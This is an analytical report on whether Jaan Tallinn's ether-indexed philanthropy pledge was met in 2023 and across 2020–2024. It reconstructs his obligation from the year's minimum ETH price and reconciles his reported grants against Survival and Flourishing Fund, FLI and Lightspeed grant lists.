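# Jaan Tallinn's philanthropy pledge and whether his 2023 giving met it

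## The pledge and how the 2023 obligation was computed

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build the calling service Skype and later became a large private funder of work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. In 2020 he publicly committed to fund a minimum amount of grants each year from 2020 to 2024. He tied the minimum to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency, so the dollar amount he owed changed every year. For 2023 he put the minimum at $23.8 million and reported grants of about $44 million.

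The Faraday Institute's biography, *Jaan Tallinn*, describes him as the founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing application Kazaa, and lists his 1996 degree in theoretical physics from the University of Tartu. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, which are both concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Kahn's (2020) Fortune profile, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traced his worry about AI to his time as an early investor in the London company DeepMind.

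Kahn also reported that Tallinn keeps most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency, which helps to explain the form of the pledge. Ether (ETH) is the currency of Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Its dollar price has varied widely. SoFi's *Ethereum Price History* lists a low of $0.42 in 2015, the year Ethereum launched, and a peak of $4,815 in November 2021.

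Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the grant rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which describes itself as a "virtual fund" and mostly does not hold the money itself. It collects applications, independent assessors evaluate them, and donors use the resulting recommendations to decide where to give. Several donors can take part in one round, so the round's total is not the same as Tallinn's giving. In the 2026 round, for example, many of the recommended grants were split between Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

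### What Tallinn promised in 2020

Tallinn announced his pledge in a one-sentence post on the forum LessWrong, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*. He said he had prepared a page on his own site explaining his philanthropic policies and making "a concrete commitment for 2020-2024". He gave his reason for posting as "common knowledge", a game theory term for a fact that everybody knows and that everybody knows the others know. He has reported back once for each of the five years, between late April and late May of the following year, by updating the page and posting a short summary on the forum with the amount he owed and the amount he gave.

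Those summaries are enough to rebuild the rule. In each one from 2021 on, Tallinn writes the commitment as "20k times" a price, and identifies the price as the minimum price of ETH in that calendar year. In symbols, with P(t) for the dollar price of one ETH at time t:

obligation for a year = 20,000 × the lowest P(t) in that year

The multiplier stays at 20,000 throughout. Only the price changes.

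The yearly summaries mention no fixed dollar floor that Tallinn would owe even if ether collapsed. If one existed, it made no difference in 2023, because Tallinn states his whole commitment for that year as the product of the two numbers. A floor could plausibly have mattered only in 2020, when ether was cheap. SoFi lists a 2020 low of $95.18, which makes the formula worth about $1.9 million. Tallinn gave $4.3 million that year and put this at about twice his commitment, which fits either the formula alone or a floor of around $2 million. A floor of that size would be less than a tenth of what the formula required for 2023.

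The pledge counts "endpoint grants", which are grants to the organisation or person who will do the work. Money for charity often passes through several hands, so a count of every transfer would include the same dollar more than once. For example, SFF started in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to humanity. The Initiative had received the money from Tallinn. If SFF then passed all of it on to research groups, the three transfers would add up to about $6 million, though the research groups received only about $2 million.

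The yearly summaries do not formally define "endpoint grant", but they do show how Tallinn applied the term. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports $22 million of endpoint grants, including $1.9 million to regranters, which are organisations that pass money on as grants of their own. Among them were the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants mostly to people working on long-term risks, and the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations in order to spend them much later. Tallinn acknowledged that some of the $1.9 million probably did not belong in the total, but he left it in because he was far enough above his commitment for it not to matter.

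So only the part of a gift that a regranter has passed on seems to count. The wording of the later reports is consistent with this. Tallinn wrote that he "made" endpoint grants in his report for 2021, but that his donations "funded" them in the reports for 2023 and 2024. "Funded" fits a donor who gives to an intermediary and then counts the grants the intermediary makes.

The term doesn't fully settle which year a grant counts toward. In the 2021 report, Tallinn mentioned a substantial charitable project that he had left out and might report retroactively, either the next year or in 2024. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* gives an early figure for 2025 that leaves out "2024 grants that were slow to disburse", which suggests that he assigns a grant to the year of the decision even when the money arrives later. Neither practice is odd for a donor on this scale, but someone who added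 up his bank transfers by date might not arrive at exactly his totals.

### The sum for 2023

Posting under his first name, jaan (2024), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*, gave the minimum price of ETH in 2023 as $1,190.03. The rest is one multiplication:

- 20,000 × $1,190 = $23,800,000
- 20,000 × $0.03 = $600
- obligation for 2023 = $23,800,600

He rounded this to $23.8 million. Against it he set $44 million of endpoint grants, or $43.2 million without software development and administrative costs.

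Tallinn's minimum price is easy to check roughly. *2023 Ethereum Return* (PK, 2024), on the personal finance site DQYDJ, lists ether's opening price for the year as $1,196.71, $6.68 above his minimum. *Ethereum Price in 2023*, a table on the site Official Data, lists the price on the first of each month, and every price from February to December is at least $1,628. The minimum therefore almost certainly occurred in January, most likely in the first days of the month, before the price recovered.

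### What the minimum price does

Tallinn based his pledge on the value of 20,000 ETH at the year's lowest price. The summaries do not explain why he chose this over a fixed dollar amount or the value of 20,000 ETH on a fixed date.

The main advantage of setting the obligation at 20,000 times the year's lowest ETH price is that a donor who holds 20,000 ETH can always pay it. Whatever day he sells that year, the price is at least the year's low, so the sale raises at least the obligation. A promise in dollars offers no such protection. In January 2018, according to Kahn, Tallinn gave the London company Faculty AI 350 ETH, then worth about $434,000. SoFi lists a low of $82.83 for ETH that year. If Tallinn had instead promised Faculty $434,000 in cash and sold ETH at that low to raise it, he would have needed about 5,240 ETH, fifteen times as many.

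The formula leaves out the costs of selling ether. Exchanges charge fees, and a very large sale can push the price down. Tax may matter more. Tallinn told Kahn that he gave Faculty cryptocurrency because cashing it out first would have incurred unnecessary capital gains tax and made the gift smaller. A donor who gives ether directly avoids that tax.

Using the year's minimum price also lets the donor calculate, on any date, the most he can end up owing. This ceiling is 20,000 times the lowest price so far, which can fall as the year goes on but cannot rise. In 2023 the ceiling was $23.93 million at the opening price, and the final obligation was only $133,600 lower. On New Year's Day, Tallinn could have calculated a maximum that turned out to be within one per cent of what he owed.

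In 2022, by contrast, ether reached its high on 4 January, at $3,876.79, according to DQYDJ's *The 2022 Ethereum Return*. At that price 20,000 ETH were worth $77.5 million. By the end of June a collapse in the price had reduced the obligation to $19.9 million, where it stayed.

All of this favours the donor at the recipients' expense. Ether's lowest price of the year sets the amount owed for the whole year, however high it trades on other days. In 2023 the price nearly doubled between January and December, but the obligation did not increase. Tallinn could have met it by selling about 13,300 ETH at the year's average price, or about 10,400 at the closing price on 31 December. Describing the pledge as "20,000 ETH a year" therefore overstates it, since he would have needed to sell the full 20,000 only at the year's lowest price.

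### Which lowest price

Ether's minimum price for a year depends on the exchange and on how the price is measured. Ether trades on many exchanges at slightly different prices. It has no official closing price because trading never stops, so websites that publish a daily "close" use the price at a set hour. The lowest trade of a year can be well below the lowest daily close, because the price may drop sharply and recover within hours. Tallinn's summaries give the minimum to the cent without naming an exchange, data provider or hour.

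His 2022 figure, $993.64, is the best test because that year's crash widened the gap between the two measures. DQYDJ, working from CoinMarketCap data, records a trade at $896.11 on 18 June 2022, and MetalCharts' *Ethereum Price in 2022* gives a low of $881.96. Tallinn's figure is about $100 above both, so he cannot have meant the lowest trade in either series. A lowest daily close would explain the difference well.

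The evidence from the other years is less clear. Tallinn used $718.11 for 2021, and SoFi lists the same low. SoFi's text describes the 2015 low as a closing price, which might suggest that all the lows in its table are closing prices. That inference would be hard to defend, though, because at least one entry is doubtful. The table lists the 2018 high as $1,119.37, while the Faculty gift implies a price of about $1,240 in January of that year.

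Tallinn's 2023 figure of $1,190.03 is slightly below both available prices for New Year's Day, PK's opening price for the year ($1,196.71) and the price implied by Official Data's monthly changes ($1,200.96). It looks more like an intraday low than a close, although a close on another exchange could also produce it. The 2024 figure is exactly $2,100.00, and such a round number seems more likely to be a single trade than an average across many exchanges. It seems quite possible that Tallinn did not take the minimum the same way every year.

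In 2022, the lowest trade that DQYDJ records would have made the obligation $17.9 million, so Tallinn increased his obligation by almost $2 million by using the lowest daily close instead. His choice also weakens the guarantee that the donor can always pay, because the guarantee then covers only sales at the daily close. Someone who sold 20,000 ETH at the lowest price on 18 June would have fallen almost $2 million short.

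The choice of price measure barely matters for 2023 because ether did not crash that year. Replacing Tallinn's figure with one of the two New Year's Day prices would add $133,600 or $218,600 to the $23.8 million obligation.

### The same sum at other prices

A sceptical reader may accept the arithmetic but think the minimum price is too easy a standard. The table shows how the obligation changes when the 20,000 ETH is valued at other prices. The last column compares each result with the $43.2 million that Tallinn reported, excluding software and administrative costs. The average of daily closes comes from MetalCharts' *Ethereum Price in 2023*.

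| Price of one ETH in 2023 | Dollars | Value of 20,000 ETH | $43.2 million is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum price, as Tallinn reports it | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $19.4 million more |
| Opening price, 1 January (PK) | $1,196.71 | $23.9 million | $19.3 million more |
| Mean of the twelve first-of-month prices (Official Data) | $1,758.92 | $35.2 million | $8.0 million more |
| Average of daily closes (MetalCharts) | $1,795.00 | $35.9 million | $7.3 million more |
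| Price on 1 December (Official Data) | $2,087.14 | $41.7 million | $1.5 million more |
| Closing price, 31 December (PK) | $2,281.47 | $45.6 million | $2.4 million less |

The reported grants cover the pledge at any price below $2,160, which is $43.2 million divided by 20,000. Including software and administrative costs raises that limit to $2,200. The true minimum price would have to be more than 80 per cent above Tallinn's figure to reach either limit, and prices on different exchanges differ by far less than that.

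The average is probably the fairest of the stricter measures, because it approximates selling a little ether at a time throughout the year. The reported grants exceed it by $7.3 million.

Only the year-end price gives a shortfall, and it would make a poor basis for a pledge. Under a year-end rule, a donor who sold 20,000 ETH on 1 July 2023 at $1,924.57 and gave away all $38.5 million would have learned on 31 December that he owed another $7.1 million, with none of that ether left to pay it. Tallinn's pledge had no such rule. The row is useful mainly for showing how far one must depart from the pledge's terms before the 2023 total falls short.

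Tallinn's obligation changes from year to year, so the figure for one year can't be applied to another. The $42 million in his report for 2024 is 20,000 times that year's minimum of $2,100 and applies only to 2024. His 2023 grants would just have covered that amount, but a reader who took it as the yearly sum would wrongly conclude that he fell $20 million short in 2021, when he owed $14.4 million and gave $22 million.

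## What Tallinn gave in 2023 and what counts towards the pledge

The $43.2 million total for 2023, which excludes software development and administrative costs, is the safer of Tallinn's two totals to compare with his obligation. The pledge counts only endpoint grants, and those costs are expenses of giving money away rather than grants.

In his report for 2024, Tallinn stopped counting these costs in his headline figure. He reported $51 million of endpoint grants "plus $2.0M in admin overhead and philanthropic software development". The $43.2 million, which also excludes these costs, is therefore the 2023 figure to compare with the $51 million. Including the costs would make little difference to the result, since they were less than 2 per cent of the 2023 total.

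### The ten largest grants

Tallinn's website lists his donations by date. Diziet, a commenter on the 2023 post by jaan, identified the ten largest. SFF ran two grant rounds in 2023, one in each half of the year, and a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, ran alongside the second. The last column shows which round or programme each grant came from.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
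| Cooperative AI Foundation | General support | $2,800,000 | Outside both rounds |
| Alignment Research Center | Evaluations team | $1,846,000 | SFF, first half |
| Center for Applied Rationality | Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,733,000 | SFF, first half |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | General support | $1,327,000 | SFF, first half |
| Manifold for Charity | Manifold Markets | $1,241,000 | SFF, first half |
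| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | General support | $1,159,000 | SFF, first half |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab | $1,000,000 | Outside both rounds |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Max Tegmark's research group | $1,000,000 | Tallinn's own decision, during SFF's second-half round |
| Meridian Prime | General support | $1,000,000 | Outside both rounds |
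| Center for AI Safety | General support | $909,000 | SFF and Lightspeed, second half |

The ten grants add up to about $14.0 million, roughly a third of the total. The other $29.2 million must have been split among at least 33 grants, since none was larger than $909,000. Most of these smaller grants came from the rounds, so checking the total requires checking the rounds.

### What SFF's lists contain

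The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-Process. Six evaluators took part in the first-half round, according to the *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). Each stated the value of a further dollar to each applicant, and an algorithm distributed the money by following each evaluator's valuations in turn. The funders decided how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. SFF then publishes a list of recommended grants and warns that some might not happen.

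Some applicants had already received a Speculation Grant, an early payment made before the round finished. SFF deducts this payment from the recommended amount. If the payment was larger, it replaces the recommendation. For example, SFF recommended $116,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had already been awarded $315,000, so its grant was $315,000. Adding the two figures would overstate what it received.

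The recommendations in the first-half list add up to $20.54 million. Using the larger figure for the Centre for the Governance of AI raises this to $20.74 million.

### Taking out the Future of Life Institute's share

The $20.74 million includes money from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the other funder in both 2023 rounds. SFF's first-half announcement gives one amount per recipient without dividing it between Tallinn and FLI. Austin (2023) reposted the list that April in *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*. Vipul Naik commented there that the breakdown was missing, and suggested working it out by comparing SFF's list with FLI's grants page and Tallinn's donations page.

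The method works well for the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which was building tests of what advanced AI models can do. SFF lists $3,247,000 for the team and Tallinn's page lists $1,846,000, a difference of $1,401,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) records a grant of exactly that amount to the same team.

The same subtraction works with FLI's pages for four other grants. *FAR AI, Inc* (2023) and *Redwood Research Group, Inc* (2023) cover two organisations that do technical AI safety research. *The University of Chicago* (2023) covers the university's Existential Risk Laboratory, and *Ought, Inc* (2023) covers a research lab that was building an AI research assistant.

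| Recipient | SFF's list | FLI's grant | Left for Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center, evaluations team | $3,247,000 | $1,401,000 | $1,846,000 |
| FAR AI, general support | $2,028,000 | $1,858,000 | $170,000 |
| Redwood Research | $1,098,000 | $500,000 | $598,000 |
| University of Chicago | $380,000 | $380,000 | $0 |
| Ought | $358,000 | $358,000 | $0 |
| Total | $7,111,000 | $4,497,000 | $2,614,000 |

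In the FAR AI row, the $170,000 left for Tallinn also exactly matches the Speculation Grant that FAR AI had already received, so it looks as though Tallinn funded that early payment and FLI funded the rest.

Diziet's list of Tallinn's ten largest grants also supports the subtraction. If Tallinn had funded the FAR AI and Redwood grants by himself, both would be on the list, but neither is. A separate $1,063,000 recommendation for FAR AI's "Labs" project is also missing, and no FLI grant explains that. It is probably missing because Tallinn's page splits it into a $380,000 Speculation Grant and the remaining $683,000, neither of which is large enough to make the list.

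The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also keeps a list of all its recommendations since about 2019, but the list's funder column is misleading for the first half of 2023. SFF put Tallinn's name beside every grant in that round, including those to Ought and the University of Chicago that FLI paid for in full. Someone who relied on the list would overstate Tallinn's giving by at least $4.5 million.

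Subtracting the five FLI grants puts Tallinn's share of the first-half round at about $16.2 million. His share may be lower. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* also includes the AI Objectives Institute, the Center for AI Safety, a collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and a policy programme at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. SFF's first-half list has entries for the same four organisations, totalling $1.67 million. If FLI paid all of that, Tallinn's share falls to about $14.6 million.

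The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in decisions about AI, probably doesn't belong in this subtraction, because its grants from SFF and FLI look like separate gifts. SFF recommended $300,000 for general support. FLI's *Collective Intelligence Project* (2023), published in October, three months after the other grants, records $150,000 for one named project.

### The second-half round and Lightspeed

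For the second half of the year, SFF did publish a breakdown by funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) expected the round to distribute $21.29 million, including the Lightspeed grants, which Tallinn had asked it to add to the announcement. The columns of its table add up as follows:

| Part of the second-half total | Amount |
|---|---|
| S-Process recommendations, Tallinn | $7.61 million |
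| S-Process recommendations, FLI | $1.55 million |
| Lightspeed Grants | $9.62 million |
| Speculation Grants, where they exceeded the recommendations | $1.73 million |
| Tallinn's grant to MIT, where it exceeded the recommendation | $0.78 million |
| Total | $21.29 million |

FLI's $1.55 million went to AI Impacts, the Oxford China Policy Lab, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and The Future Society. The rest of the total, about $19.7 million, came from Tallinn.

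The $9.62 million figure for Lightspeed is based on the assumption that all of it was Tallinn's money. That is the most natural reading, since SFF lists the amount in a column headed with his name. But SFF also describes him as Lightspeed's largest funder, which suggests there were others. If the column includes their money, he gave less than $9.62 million.

Tallinn did count at least some Lightspeed money. SFF's table lists $893,000 for the Center for AI Safety through the S-Process and $16,154 through Lightspeed. Tallinn's page gives $909,000 for the Center, which is the rounded total of the two.

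Tallinn's grant to MIT shows how SFF's rule prevents double counting. He gave Tegmark's group $1,000,000 before the round had finished, and the S-Process then recommended $223,000. Under the rule, the larger amount replaced the smaller, so Tallinn's page lists $1,000,000 rather than $1,223,000. The rule makes a larger difference for the ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, which trains new AI safety researchers. The table lists three amounts for it: $297,818 from Lightspeed, $48,000 from the S-Process and an $885,000 Speculation Grant. These add up to $1.23 million, but the programme was due to receive only the $885,000. SFF's total of $21.29 million already includes this correction.

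### Adding the channels

The three largest grants from outside the rounds, to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Carnegie Mellon and Meridian Prime, add $4.8 million. SFF's rules leave funders free to make grants that the S-Process did not recommend, so there is nothing unusual about them. With the rounds, they give an approximate total for the year:

| Channel | Tallinn's share | If FLI paid all the uncertain first-half grants |
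|---|---|---|
| SFF, first half | $16.2 million | $14.6 million |
| SFF and Lightspeed, second half | $19.7 million | $19.7 million |
| Three grants outside the rounds | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Total | $40.8 million | $39.1 million |
| Tallinn's reported total | $43.2 million | $43.2 million |
| Difference | $2.4 million | $4.1 million |

The published lists therefore account for between 91 and 94 per cent of what Tallinn reported. Smaller grants outside the rounds could easily make up the difference. None could be larger than $909,000, or it would appear among the ten largest, so closing the gap would take at least three grants on the higher estimate and five on the lower. For 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists more than twenty grants from Tallinn outside the regular rounds, most between $100,000 and $700,000.

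If Tallinn had counted FLI's money as his own, his total should have been $46.8 million, which is both rounds in full plus the three outside grants. He reported $3.6 million less.

This is good evidence that the $43.2 million figure is about right, but it isn't an audit. SFF organises grants on Tallinn's behalf and he co-founded FLI, so neither is fully independent of him. The recommendations also show what the funders intended to pay, and recipients' accounts would be better evidence of what they received.

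### Regranters

Tallinn's doubt about the $1.9 million he gave to four regranters in 2021 also applies to 2023. The clearest case is the Long-Term Future Fund, one of those four. SFF's second-half table lists $564,000 for it through the S-Process and $197,659 through Lightspeed, or about $762,000 in total. The Cooperative AI Foundation is a less clear case because it funds other people's research and also runs its own programmes. Some of its $2.8 million, the largest grant of the year, might therefore be money for regranting too.

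It is uncertain how much of this money Tallinn included. In the two 2021 rounds, SFF recommended that he give $2.79 million to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, two of the four, which is $0.9 million more than he reported for all four together. He must have left some of it out or assigned it to another year, and he may have done the same in 2023.

Many other grants pass through an intermediary without raising this doubt. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, received its $1,733,000 through the Center for Applied Rationality. The Center was the legal recipient, but the money was for Lightcone from the start, whereas a regranter chooses the final recipients after the donor has paid.

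### Grants to companies

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first opened its grant rounds to for-profit companies in the second half of 2023. Its *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) invited companies to apply for grants to pursue philanthropic aims, and the funder would receive no shares in return. SFF expected most or all of this money to come from Tallinn, through a sister organisation called Survival and Flourishing .Com, and none from the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

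Three recipients in the second-half table have no receiving charity:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models: $882,500
- Center for AI Safety Action Fund: $600,000
- Amodo Design: $41,000

The Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, not a business, which leaves about $924,000 for the other two. Even that may overstate the amount that went to businesses, because an organisation with no receiving charity is not necessarily run for profit. In 2024 Apollo received its SFF grant through the charity Rethink Priorities.

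Whether such grants count depends on how one interprets the pledge. Tallinn promised endpoint grants, and a company that does the work itself is as much an endpoint as a university is. A reader who thinks of philanthropy as gifts to charities might still exclude grants to companies. An investment would be different because Tallinn could get his money back with a profit.

### Recommended but not yet paid

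SFF planned to distribute the second-half money by the end of September 2023, but some of it was not ready when the announcement appeared. More than sixty Lightspeed grants, worth about $4.7 million in total, still had "TBD" in place of a receiving charity. Lightspeed also made its awards in two tranches, of about $5.67 million and $3.95 million. Some of this money could have reached its recipients in 2024, or not at all.

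Such delays cast more doubt on the reconstruction from SFF's lists than on Tallinn's own total. He took that total from a page of dated donations and published it in May 2024, months after the rounds had closed. By then he would have known about most of the grants that had fallen through.

The first-half round also includes $2.17 million in Speculation Grants, some of which applicants may have received before January 2023. However, the 2023 total does not seem to include large grants from the previous round. In the second half of 2022, SFF recommended that Tallinn give $2,179,000 to the Alignment Research Center and $1,000,000 to Lightcone. Either grant would have ranked among his ten largest of 2023 if he had entered it as a single donation for that year, but neither appears.

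## Whether the pledge was met, in 2023 and over five years

Tallinn met his pledge for 2023. He owed $23.8 million and, according to jaan, his donations funded $43.2 million of endpoint grants, 1.8 times as much. The surplus was $19.4 million, so the total would fall below his obligation only if more than about 45 per cent of the grant money did not count.

The result doesn't depend on any single grant. Even without the ten largest, which total about $14.0 million, the remaining $29.2 million would exceed the obligation by $5.4 million. Tallinn would have missed the pledge only if whole categories of grants were ineligible or his total were badly wrong.

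### Stricter rules for what counts

The table removes the doubtful categories one at a time, using strict assumptions for each. The Lightspeed row excludes about $0.5 million already removed in the rows above.

| Category removed | Amount | Total left | Above the obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $43.2 million | $19.4 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund, a regranter | $0.8 million | $42.4 million | $18.6 million |
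| Cooperative AI Foundation, a possible regranter | $2.8 million | $39.6 million | $15.8 million |
| Apollo Research, Amodo Design and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had no receiving charity | $1.5 million | $38.1 million | $14.3 million |
| The rest of Lightspeed Grants | $9.1 million | $29.0 million | $5.2 million |
| First-half Speculation Grants, some perhaps paid in 2022 | $2.2 million | $26.9 million | $3.1 million |

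A more reasonable strict count would remove only the Long-Term Future Fund, the two probable companies and Lightspeed's second tranche, leaving nearly $38 million. It would keep the Cooperative AI Foundation, which runs its own programmes; the Action Fund, which is not a business; and Lightspeed's first tranche, which made up much of the Lightspeed money and probably went out in 2023.

A reader could also exclude the $2.4 million to $4.1 million that the published grant lists don't account for. After all the removals in the table, this would leave $24.4 million if the gap is $2.4 million, or about $23 million if it is $4.1 million. Only the second figure is below the obligation, and reaching it requires rejecting every doubtful grant, assuming that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid all the uncertain first-half grants, and disbelieving Tallinn about the unlisted money.

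### Late payments

Timing is the only objection that could by itself put Tallinn's 2023 giving below the pledge. His share of the second-half round, including Lightspeed, was about $19.7 million. If all of it had reached its recipients in 2024, and the pledge counted grants by date of payment, his 2023 total would drop to $23.5 million, about $0.3 million short.

That is very unlikely. Two of his ten largest donations for 2023 came during that round: $1,000,000 to MIT and $909,000 to the Center for AI Safety. If those two stay in 2023 and everything else in the round moves to 2024, the total is $25.4 million, which still meets the pledge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also planned to distribute the money by the end of September, so almost every grant would have had to be more than three months late.

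Counting by date of payment would also bring some money into 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists about $10 million for the second round of 2022, and any of that paid in 2023 would count towards 2023. Payments that moved from 2023 into 2024 would help Tallinn meet his much larger obligation for 2024.

### The project missing from the 2021 total

Another timing problem is that Tallinn left a large charitable project out of his 2021 figures and thought he might report it later. He considered this likely if ether held its price, because SFF's S-Process could not handle such a large amount alone. His 2023 report is one of the reports in which the project might have appeared.

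Neither the report nor his summaries for 2022 and 2024 mention it. The collapse in ether's price in 2022 had also removed much of the need for a project larger than SFF could handle.

Tallinn could still have included the 2021 project in the 2023 total without saying so. At most $8.9 million of that total came from outside the known rounds: $4.8 million in the three large grants, and up to $4.1 million in smaller grants that the grant lists don't show. Even if all of this was for the 2021 project, the total without it would be $34.3 million. If he never reported the project, his published totals understate what he gave.

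### The other four years

The table uses totals without administrative costs where Tallinn separated them, which he first did for 2022. The obligation for 2020 is only approximate.

| Year | Obligation | Reported grants | Surplus | Grants as a multiple of the obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $2 million | $4.3 million | about $2 million | about 2 |
| 2021 | $14.4 million | $22 million | $7.6 million | 1.5 |
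| 2022 | $19.9 million | $22.9 million | $3.0 million | 1.15 |
| 2023 | $23.8 million | $43.2 million | $19.4 million | 1.8 |
| 2024 | $42 million | $51 million | $9 million | 1.2 |
| Total | about $102 million | $143.4 million | about $41 million | 1.4 |

By his own figures, Tallinn met the pledge every year. He gave about 40 per cent more than it required over the five years, and nearly half of the surplus came from 2023.

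His smallest margin in percentage terms was in 2022, when he exceeded the obligation by 15 per cent. The surplus in dollars was smaller in 2020, but so were the obligation and his giving. Between 2021 and 2022 the minimum price rose by 38 per cent, while his giving rose by 4 per cent.

The claim that Tallinn met his pledge is therefore easier to challenge for 2022 than for 2023. He would have missed it in 2022 if 13 per cent of that year's grants were disqualified, and in 2024 if 18 per cent were. Disputes over regranters or late payments that don't change the result for 2023 could change it for either of those years.

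### What outsiders can check

All the reported totals come from Tallinn himself. He seems to do at least some of the accounting, since he said in a comment on his 2022 report that he had just spent several days writing code to combine and clean up his philanthropy data. SFF's lists of recommended grants provide a partial check on the totals.

The next table compares each obligation with the grants attributed to Tallinn in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists. The 2023 figure includes Lightspeed and uses the largest deduction for FLI's share. The figures for other years rely on the funder column in the fund's full list of recommendations, which was wrong for some grants in the first half of 2023 and could contain similar errors elsewhere.

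| Year | Obligation | Tallinn's grants on SFF's lists | Compared with the obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $14.4 million | $18.4 million | $4.0 million more |
| 2022 | $19.9 million | $18.2 million | $1.7 million less |
| 2023 | $23.8 million | at least $34.3 million | at least $10.5 million more |
| 2024 | $42 million | $39.2 million | $2.8 million less |

SFF's lists are enough to confirm the result for 2021 and 2023. The 2021 result holds even without the $2.79 million for the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, since $15.6 million remains. Confirming the result for 2022 and 2024 also requires evidence of grants Tallinn made elsewhere. The 2020 result is difficult to check this way because SFF's two rounds distributed $5.4 million that year, more than Tallinn's total, so some of the money must have come from other funders or counted towards another year.

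The 2024 figure combines $19.9 million from the main round, $2.7 million from a round for security hardware in AI chips, and $16.6 million from SFF's Initiative Committee. The committee is a small group that includes Tallinn and makes grants without waiting for applications. Its largest grant that year was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

Tallinn may still have met the pledge in the years with shortfalls, because SFF's lists don't include all his giving. In an exchange on LessWrong, probably in 2025, he wrote that about half of his philanthropy was not on SFF's page. His own figures for 2024 suggest a smaller share, since SFF's lists cover about 77 per cent of the $51 million he reported. He may have been speaking loosely, or including gifts that he doesn't count as endpoint grants. To meet the 2024 obligation, he needed only $2.8 million from outside the lists,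 and he reported $11.8 million.

Sources differ on SFF's total for 2023. Longterm Wiki's February 2026 copy of SFF's homepage lists $33 million, while the two round announcements add up to $42.3 million. The difference is close to the $9.62 million from Lightspeed, so the homepage probably excludes Lightspeed. After the largest deduction for FLI, about $25 million of the homepage total would still be Tallinn's, so SFF's own rounds were enough to meet the pledge without Lightspeed or any of his separate grants.

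### Whether the pledge asked too little

A critic could reasonably say that a pledge set at the year's lowest price is easy to meet for a donor whose assets are growing quickly, which makes meeting it less impressive.

One way to judge the objection is to divide Tallinn's reported grants for each year by 20,000, which gives the highest price they would have covered.

| Year | Minimum price | Highest price the grants would cover | Room above the minimum |
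|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718.11 | $1,100 | 53% |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $1,145 | 15% |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $2,160 | 82% |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $2,550 | 21% |

The objection is weakest for 2023, when his grants also exceeded the value of 20,000 ETH at the year's average price. It is stronger for 2021 and 2022. Ether was still worth more than $3,800 in early January 2022, so a pledge based on that year's average price would almost certainly have required more than the $22.9 million he gave. A pledge based on the average price would probably have exceeded his giving in 2021 too, when the price rose from a low of $718 to a peak of $4,815. In both years, he probably met the pledge only because it used the minimum price.

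Tallinn's LessWrong exchange is relevant here, although it was about how much he gives rather than the pledge's formula. A commenter pointed out that SFF's grants had grown from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, but that evaluators still couldn't make some grants they wanted. Tallinn's net worth seemed to the commenter large enough to cover more, so they asked whether liquidity was the problem. Tallinn agreed that it was, and also cited crypto prices and grants missing from SFF's page. He disputed part of the premise, saying that the S-Process has no hard cutoff between funded and unfunded grants because it combines estimates of what each additional dollar is worth.

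A wealthy donor has good reason to give less than his net worth suggests if some of his assets, such as shares in private companies, are hard to sell. This is a weaker defence of the minimum-price rule, since ether trades at all hours. The volatility of crypto prices is a better defence, because a collapse like that of 2022 can wipe out most of a planned gift.

Tallinn also said in the exchange that the amount he gives is correlated with his net worth. His reported giving rose every year from 2020 to 2024, as did the minimum price from 2021 on. But the yearly summaries don't include his net worth, so they can't show whether the share he gave grew or shrank.

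### Giving after 2024

The pledge ended with the 2024 results. Tallinn wrote in April 2025 that his philanthropy would continue. He had already made more than $4 million in endpoint grants in the first quarter and promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) put the round's expected total at $34.9 million, with Tallinn as the only funder. This was well above the $10 million to $20 million that SFF had estimated.

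About $9.7 million of this was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. For example, $1,392,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute depended on outside donations. Applicants could decline matching, but the algorithm gave a boost to those who accepted, because it took the outside money into account. Tallinn described matching as an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, since SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". The unconditional part of the round was about $25.2 million, two and a half times his promise.

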